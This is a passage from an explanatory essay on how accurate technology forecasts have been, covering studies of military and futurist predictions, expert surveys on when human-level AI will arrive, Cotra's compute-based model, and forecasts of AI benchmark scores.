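Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher hit rate for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. They took 81 statements about what ground warfare would be like in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Between four and ten senior Army scientists graded each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). After Kott and Perconti settled disagreements between the graders, the average grade was 0.76.

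They counted a technology as available if a complete system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They chose this rule because whether an army adopts a weapon depends on wars and politics as well as technology, so the study tests only forecasts of capability. By the same rule, a forecast of the Picturephone would count as entirely correct, because AT&T built, tested and sold it.

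The result also depends on the score a statement needs to count as right. The hit rate is 81 per cent if a score of at least 0.5 is enough, but 73 per cent if the score must be above 0.5. Kott and Perconti also report that 89 per cent of the statements pointed to a promising area of research. That is a very weak test, because a forecast of a weapon by 2020 can pass it even if nobody has built one.

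As in Albright's study, the forecasts about information did best. Statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50.

Kott and Perconti made two choices that lowered the score. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", and they published their grades in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due. The list also includes some opposite predictions, which raised the score because some of them were likely to be right whatever happened. For example, one statement says that lasers on aircraft will be able to destroy other aircraft, and another says that no ground vehicle or aircraft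 will have laser weapons.

Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they graded only the technologies someone had predicted, not the ones that arrived without warning. The other studies here have the same limitation. A forecaster who correctly predicts nine minor inventions and misses the most important one still gets a perfect score. The British parliamentary committee whose 2018 report on AI never mentioned large language models could have done well in such a study.

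### The dispute over futurists

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future, has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave the count behind this figure: of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and calculated an accuracy rate of 7 per cent.

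Counting near misses as correct explains little of this gap, because Kurzweil would still score 78 per cent without those 12 predictions. Most of the difference must come from how the graders read each prediction or which statements they counted. Giving each prediction a probability and a clear grading rule in advance would have prevented most of the dispute.

Luu's account of one prediction shows why he grades Kurzweil harshly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. Luu replies that life expectancy was then rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that its growth since 1950 had been roughly steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of more than a year every year to 2029.

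Luu set out to grade everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent for accuracy and the writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. For comparison, he also graded people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

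Caplan's perfect score also shows that a hit rate doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. He mostly made conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. This is a sensible way to win bets, but it doesn't show that he could have answered Kurzweil's questions. Muehlhauser gives the extreme example that anyone can be right by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

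Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view of futurists than Luu did. He relied on the consultancy Arb Research's grading of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He titled his June 2022 post, listed in EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, "The track record of futurists seems … fine". Karnofsky and Luu could both be right, since they judged different people and may have applied different standards. Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent would be a fine record for authors who were listing interesting possibilities, but a poor one for authors who were 90 per cent sure.

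Luu thinks good predictors know their subject in depth and learn from their errors, while poor ones apply a single big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. This is compatible with the Tauri Group's finding that extending trends works well. Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy started from too high a number and assumed that growth would speed up. Continuing the measured trend would have produced a much better forecast.

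### Forecasts graded after 25 years

In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts are when made ten or more years ahead, and concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts. He found that vague wording made them hard to check, and that the data needed to check them often no longer exist in the same form. For instance, a 1967 forecast gave the American population aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the sources the graders found counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Few had reason to expect anyone to check their work, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

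The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a project that asked experts for probabilities on precise political questions. Muehlhauser found in the published scores that the experts had little skill on short-range forecasts but kept most of it on longer ones, although people often cite the project for the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance after about five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points at lead times of one or two years, and about 16 points for the longer forecasts, which were mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16 to 13 per cent.

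The decline also depends on who is forecasting. In a later tournament run by Tetlock's team, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier rounds, did substantially better than chance a year out, and about as well as they did four months out.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 with lead times of 5, 10 and 25 years. Some could not be graded until 2022. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, how likely national borders were to change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, so forecasters have some hope of predicting them 25 years ahead.

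Such questions ask for the chance that something happens at any time before a date, and this chance grows as the period gets longer. If the probability in one period is f and the risk stays constant, the probability over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who gives 4 per cent for five years should therefore give about 18 per cent for 25 years, because 1 − 0.96⁵ = 0.18. People tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up this way, so they can understand a country's nuclear ambitions well and still give a poor long-range forecast.

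Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists did, but they had no such advantage on borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors say this result undercuts the common view that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists, though it does so only for nuclear weapons, one of their two subjects. Accuracy also fell faster as the lead time grew on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

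The results also depend on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. The study is reasonable evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but we can't tell from it how common this is, especially for technology.

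### What holds across the studies

The next table sets the main results for technology side by side, together with Mullins's broader set.

| Study | Lead time | When a forecast counts as right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | up to 33 years | Judges' average grade is 2 or lower | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years | Event comes within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | over 10 years | Same | 14% |
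| Mullins | 10 years or more | Same | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | Working system exists (average grade) | 76% |

We can't average these rates or conclude that military forecasters are the best, because the studies used different grading rules and their forecasts differed in difficulty. Two studies got different results even for the same book, *The Year 2000*. Mullins's team judged 12 of 32 forecasts right, or 38 per cent, while Albright judged 45 per cent of the book's list of innovations right. Comparisons within a study are safer, since the same graders applied the same rule to every group.

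The clearest of these comparisons is that forecasts of computing and information technologies were more accurate than forecasts in other fields. Albright's study, Kott and Perconti's and the Tauri Group's 2012 study all found this. They used different forecasts and at least two different rules, so the result probably doesn't depend on one method. The reason for it is less certain. Albright credits steady improvement and falling costs, which fits the success of price forecasts for solar panels, but Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

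A technology's effects on the world seem to be harder to forecast than the technology itself. Wise found this directly, and Mullins's results also suggest it. Only 17 of the 91 economic forecasts she graded were right, compared with 47 of the 128 about technology. But the economic forecasts were mostly about growth and output rather than the effects of any one invention, and more than half came from games and scenarios, which did poorly in general.

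Studies disagree about how accuracy changes with how far ahead a forecast looks. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply after ten years, but Mullins found no further decline between ten years and more than twenty. In Tetlock's data, the speed of the decline depended on the subject. A forecast for 2050 is probably less reliable than one for 2030, but these studies don't establish a general rate of decline. For technologies with a long record of costs, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a better estimate.

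Forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than expert opinion in both the 2012 and the 2018 studies. These results are weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide, because Mullins led both and the expert forecasts in the second came almost entirely from one report. Some support comes from another team, Meng and colleagues, who compared energy forecasts and also found that models did better than experts.

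These studies show no consistent direction of error and no simple rule about whom to trust. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in most fields, and the balance Mullins reports between early and late forecasts leaves out events that never happened. Expertise made little difference in Wise's data. In the Tauri Group's data, it helped forecasters predict whether an event would happen, and in Tetlock's, it helped with one of two subjects.

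The data support the sceptic's premise that a large share of technology forecasts turned out wrong. More than half failed in Wise's, Albright's and the Tauri Group's data. But the forecasts these studies count as wrong include one of women's employment that missed by six per cent and a ten-year forecast of a technology that arrived four years late, as well as one of human hibernation, which never arrived.

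## Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. The dates given in the earliest predictions passed long ago without it. Most later predictions give dates that are still in the future, so nobody can grade them the way Albright and Mullins graded older forecasts. We can still check whether the predicted dates keep moving later, how much they depend on the wording of the question, and whether the same experts were right about nearer milestones.

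### What the founders of AI predicted

Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which came true 29 years late, dates from a talk Simon gave in 1957. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued. He said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no date for this last prediction, so nobody can score it. Muehlhauser, who read the original texts of many early predictions for his 2016 study, thinks Simon seemed to mean the next few decades.

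In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon was relying on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it is more efficient to use them where their lead is greatest and leave people the jobs where it is smallest.

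The context of Simon's forecast matters because he distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. He correctly predicted that people would still have plenty of work in 1980. But his prediction about what machines would be able to do was as sweeping as critics say, and it was false in 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more careful in 1961, when he was 33, saying that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute, though Minsky died in 2016 without seeing it happen. He made a bolder prediction in 1967, writing that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by the end of the 1990s, but it did not.

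The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. When Minsky saw the article, he vehemently denied having said this. The journalist, Brad Darrach, made clear errors elsewhere, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and writing that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so we don't know what he expected in 1970 and shouldn't count the quotation against him.

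Famous quotations also give a poor idea of what most researchers thought. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Only 27 per cent said within 20 years, while 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. No computer had reached that level in all areas by 2022, so the largest group was right. A majority expected it too soon, but most of them were much less optimistic than Simon. The survey didn't record how confident respondents were, so we can't calculate a Brier score.

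### One wave of hype or several?

Muehlhauser tested the claim that people in the field habitually overhype AI. He found only one period, from about 1956 to 1973, when leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. By the mid-1970s, most of them had realized how hard the problem was.

In the second boom, in the early 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied the rules a human specialist would use to a single narrow task. One of them configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. During these years hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolations of computer power, not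 on excitement about expert systems.

Researchers also remembered the earlier failure. In 1984, near the height of the boom, a panel of senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", which is where the term comes from. The expert-systems boom is therefore evidence about forecasts of AI's commercial use. For human-level AI, the record before the 1990s contains only one clear episode of over-optimism, which is weak evidence that forecasters are habitually over-optimistic.

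Muehlhauser calls his findings impressions, and he skimmed some of the histories he used. He also points out that most early AI papers contain no predictions of how fast the field would progress. Sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish a date. If so, the published forecasts make even the first wave of hype look larger than it was.

The best-known critic of AI in the 1960s was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers who dismissed Dreyfus, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know whether he would have thought so without hindsight, so it remains unclear whether a careful reader at the time could have seen the failure coming. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital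 computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day, so his forecast was good in that narrow sense but looks much worse if taken literally.

In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. Two years later he called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but said he didn't expect spectacular results from them within the next decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in our knowledge of the brain. That forecast held up well, partly because he limited it to a period he could judge.

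### Always twenty years away?

According to a common joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away, and the mathematician I. J. Good's predictions closely fit it. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970 he predicted a machine far cleverer than any person in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central guess moved from 1979 to 1994.

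One man's forecasts don't establish a pattern. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the belief using a dataset of past predictions, but any such test depends on whose predictions the dataset contains. Muehlhauser found a serious problem with one collection of 65 forecasts, which contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had assembled. Three sources supplied 71 per cent of the forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

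The collectors also had ties to the people they were studying. One of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI, and most of the interviews had appeared on a website that MIRI created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as machine-learning researchers, would have found quite different forecasts. A survey avoids part of this problem because surveyors choose respondents by a rule, rather than by whether they have already published a date.

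### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do everything a person can, but at a higher cost, would not meet this definition. AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

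The next table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the years from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
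| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier in eight years, whereas Good's dates moved later. If forecasters had kept predicting human-level AI the same number of years away, the date would have moved eight years later.

Dates in the 2040s also appeared in an earlier survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose results first appeared in 2014, reported that the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. This survey and the one from December 2024 allow only a loose comparison, because their respondents and questions differed, but those two alone would suggest that expert opinion barely changed in a decade.

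Even within the AI Impacts series, some of the shift in predicted dates may come from changes in who answered. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six publication venues. The predicted date moved 12 years earlier between those surveys, the largest jump in the series. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in that time, so both the sample and the technology had changed. The drop from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because both samples came from six venues.

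Three revisions in the same direction might mean that researchers keep underestimating progress, as forecasters of mobile phones did throughout the 1980s and 1990s. If so, we should expect the next survey to give an earlier date again. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence of underestimation. Researchers may instead have overreacted to recent successes, as Simon may have done in 1957.

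The fourth survey also has limits. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 per cent. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers.

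### Every task or every job

The surveys also ask about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to build machines that do every job that way too. The date for full automation of labor should therefore be at most slightly later than the date when machines can do every task, but researchers gave answers that were decades apart.

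| Survey | All tasks | All jobs | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap was already present in the first survey of the series, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's median answers for full automation as 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 for an even chance and 200 for a 90 per cent chance.

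Nobody has fully explained the gap between the two dates. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey think differences in definition and wording account for part of it but find its size puzzling. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of test problems, while "every job" makes them think of particular jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, and of whatever might prevent their automation. AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about tasks, so the two dates come at least partly from different people, who had no chance to notice the conflict.

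The form of the question also affects the answers, even when the subject is the same. Some respondents to the survey gave the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent, and others gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. In 2016 the median answer from the first group was 40 years away, or 2056, while the second group's median estimate of the chance of human-level AI by then was only 30 per cent.

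These effects are larger than the changes the surveys were meant to track. Eight years of remarkable progress moved the date for all tasks by 19 years, but asking about jobs instead of tasks moves it by 56. Someone could therefore make researchers seem to expect human-level AI much sooner or much later by choosing which question to use.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Its combination of the answers about tasks and jobs gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The range is a better summary because it shows how uncertain researchers are. But averaging conflicting answers doesn't show which one people would keep if someone pointed out the conflict.

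### How the 2016 experts did on nearer milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that the most important limitation of expert surveys is that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI. They do have a track record of predicting narrower tasks. In the 2016 survey, researchers also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 such tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a bestseller. For each task, they gave the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible.

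Levermore (2023) graded the median answers six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to try, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for the work. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 milestones, and was 90 per cent confident that the right number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the experts' probabilities implied about 9.

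The experts' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Levermore tested whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, their score would have been 0.26 (in his summary) or 0.27 (in the body of his article). If they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long, it would have been 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. He concludes that the experts were fairly accurate and not clearly biased in either direction.

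The score is sensitive to single verdicts, however. It was 0.19 in the first version of the analysis, and he raised it to 0.21 after readers persuaded him to change his verdict on two milestones. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best players of the video game StarCraft, but this did not affect the score, because the experts had given that milestone 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 either way. After playing Scrabble against ChatGPT, he also decided that AI could explain its own moves in games. The experts had given that milestone 10 per cent, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average across the 32 milestones by 0.025. Changing that one verdict affected the average almost as much as moving every forecast by a factor of 1.2.

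Levermore acknowledges that such judgements are subjective. He counted only what labs had shown in public, although the question was what they could do if they tried. The experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would win at the game Angry Birds within four years and a 90 per cent chance within six. He marked this as not achieved, but perhaps no leading lab had seriously attempted it. He also rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, which he says penalizes the experts unfairly. The rounding makes little difference, as drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead gives a score of about 0.22.

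His table of milestones shows where the experts went wrong.

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The six surprises in the first row were making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering two kinds of difficult questions and explaining game play. The four disappointments in the second row were three video games and folding laundry. Researchers underestimated AI that works with language and media, and overestimated AI that plays games or handles objects. The two errors nearly cancelled out in the total, as they did in Jupiter's forecast of all digital music.

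The experts were good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach but showed little skill at predicting which. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones a 30 per cent chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. Levermore shuffled the experts' forecasts at random among the milestones and got a much worse score, 0.31. He takes this as slight evidence that they knew something about which milestones would come first, but he shuffled the forecasts only once.

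Respondents to the 2022 survey did not always know what AI could already do. Their median answers put several milestones some years away, although by Levermore's grading AI had met them before the survey went out. This makes the good overall count from 2016 weaker evidence of lasting skill.

A sharper test is now possible, because the experts gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, and those ten years ended in 2026. Forecasts from the 2023 survey can be checked in 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by then AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. Even if such forecasts prove very accurate, that would be only indirect evidence about forecasts of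 human-level AI, which is further away and harder to define.

### A date calculated from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when human-level AI would arrive instead of asking people for a date. Her "biological anchors" model compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation that developers will be able to afford. Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the model worked and how its assumptions turned out.

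Cotra first estimated how much computation would be enough. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation animal brains had performed over the course of evolution. She then weighted the resulting estimates and combined them.

She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow. Companies spend more on training each year, and each dollar buys more computing power. Researchers also find better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Multiplying these together gives the growth in effective computing power, meaning raw computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. If it grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

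years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(g)

The result was a median date in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the date forward from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with data that the research group Epoch had collected since 2020. The table shows the yearly growth factors. The bottom row applies them to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what the model had to cover according to Astral Codex Ten.

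| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computing power | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 22 | 12 |

(The 2.8 is the total of 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. Their largest error by far was in the efficiency of algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30 per cent a year but which improved by 200 per cent. Correcting that number alone would shorten the wait in the table from 22 years to 13. The error compounds, like the growth rate in AT&T's mobile-phone forecast. After five years, effective computing power was about 230 times what the model implied.

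The estimate was low because Cotra had little evidence. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. Later research showed that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and progress at the frontier of AI was faster. Cotra also assumed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower than the study suggested, because researchers can't directly measure and optimize something nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

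When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The data showed only that one input was wrong. Human-level AI has not arrived and the 2030 date is itself a forecast, so it is a mistake to say, as some accounts do, that reality has refuted Cotra's date and confirmed the new one. Other dates that forecasters gave in 2026 run from the late 2020s to the 2040s and beyond.

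Cotra's model also gave too narrow a range of dates. It put the chance of human-level AI arriving as early as the middle of the range now expected at less than 10 per cent. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticized the model for treating inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. Farmer and Lafond's formula for cost forecasts avoids this mistake by allowing for error in the estimated trend. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress vary between 30 and 200 per cent a year, the example in the table would have given a range of 13 to 22 years.

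Other critics were partly right. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress, where the large error turned out to be. Yudkowsky distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten says that no such method has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right, if current expectations are a guide, to think the 2050s were too late.

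A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a less charitable explanation for the date, suggesting that social pressure might have settled it in advance and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that she had almost no choice about this rate, because only one suitable study existed, and that even a more generous reading of it would have given a date far too late. The arithmetic supports his second point. Halving every 16 months means an improvement of about 68 per cent a year, and using that rate unchanged would have cut the wait in the table only from 22 years to 18.

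The commenter had a good answer to the first point. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date with the evidence she already had.

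## Forecasts of AI test scores and task length, 2021 to 2026

Nobody can yet check whether Cotra's date for human-level AI is right, but forecasts of test scores can be checked after a year or two. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A forecaster can predict the score that AI systems will reach on a benchmark by a given date. Since 2021 several groups have collected such forecasts, some from hundreds of people.

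### Four benchmarks in one year

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. His group had created one of them, MATH, from math competition problems. Another, MMLU, uses multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The third tests whether a system can recognize what happens in a video, and the fourth tests whether it can classify pictures altered to fool it.

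| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.85 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.97 |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 1.06 |

The forecasters also gave ranges that should have contained the result nine times in ten, but the results for MATH and MMLU were both above their ranges. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise 13 points from 44 per cent, and it rose nearly 24, a larger miss than the level error of 0.85 suggests.

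Low pay and poor software may explain some of this. Some 60 to 70 people shared the prizes, which came to about $20 each per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record that faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 per cent chance that the best MATH score would be above 50 per cent by 2026, and it passed that level in 2022.

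The size of the error on MATH depends heavily on the date. A model called Minerva scored 50.3 per cent, and its developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7 per cent, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high by a factor of 1.8. The error in timing is a fairer measure. The forecasters had expected the best score to reach 52 per cent in 2025, so it reached about that level three years early.

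Extending a trend would not have helped forecasters, because the paper that introduced MATH had reported that scores rose very slowly as models got larger. It predicted that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that the speed of progress on other new benchmarks was a better guide. On one of these, Lambada, scores had risen from 7 to 49 per cent within a year. Forecasters also had reason to give a wide range, because few people had tried MATH by 2021.

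Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters had. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, and the results on both benchmarks fell near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year but superforecasters had not. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, and Steinhardt scored his own forecasts, though he had published them and his reasoning in advance.

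### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

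Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

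If we score the olympiad forecast as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the olympiad.

The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, however. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why superforecasters expected so little of AI. The superforecasters had earned their title mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar had already warned that there was little evidence their skill extended to technical fields.

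Across all 38 questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may also depend on a small number of people, since only nine AI specialists answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and such rules do well on those, but a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

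Other questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and AI experts 9 per cent. Participants' accuracy so far is little help in deciding whom to trust on such questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

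### Enthusiasts and experts on 2025

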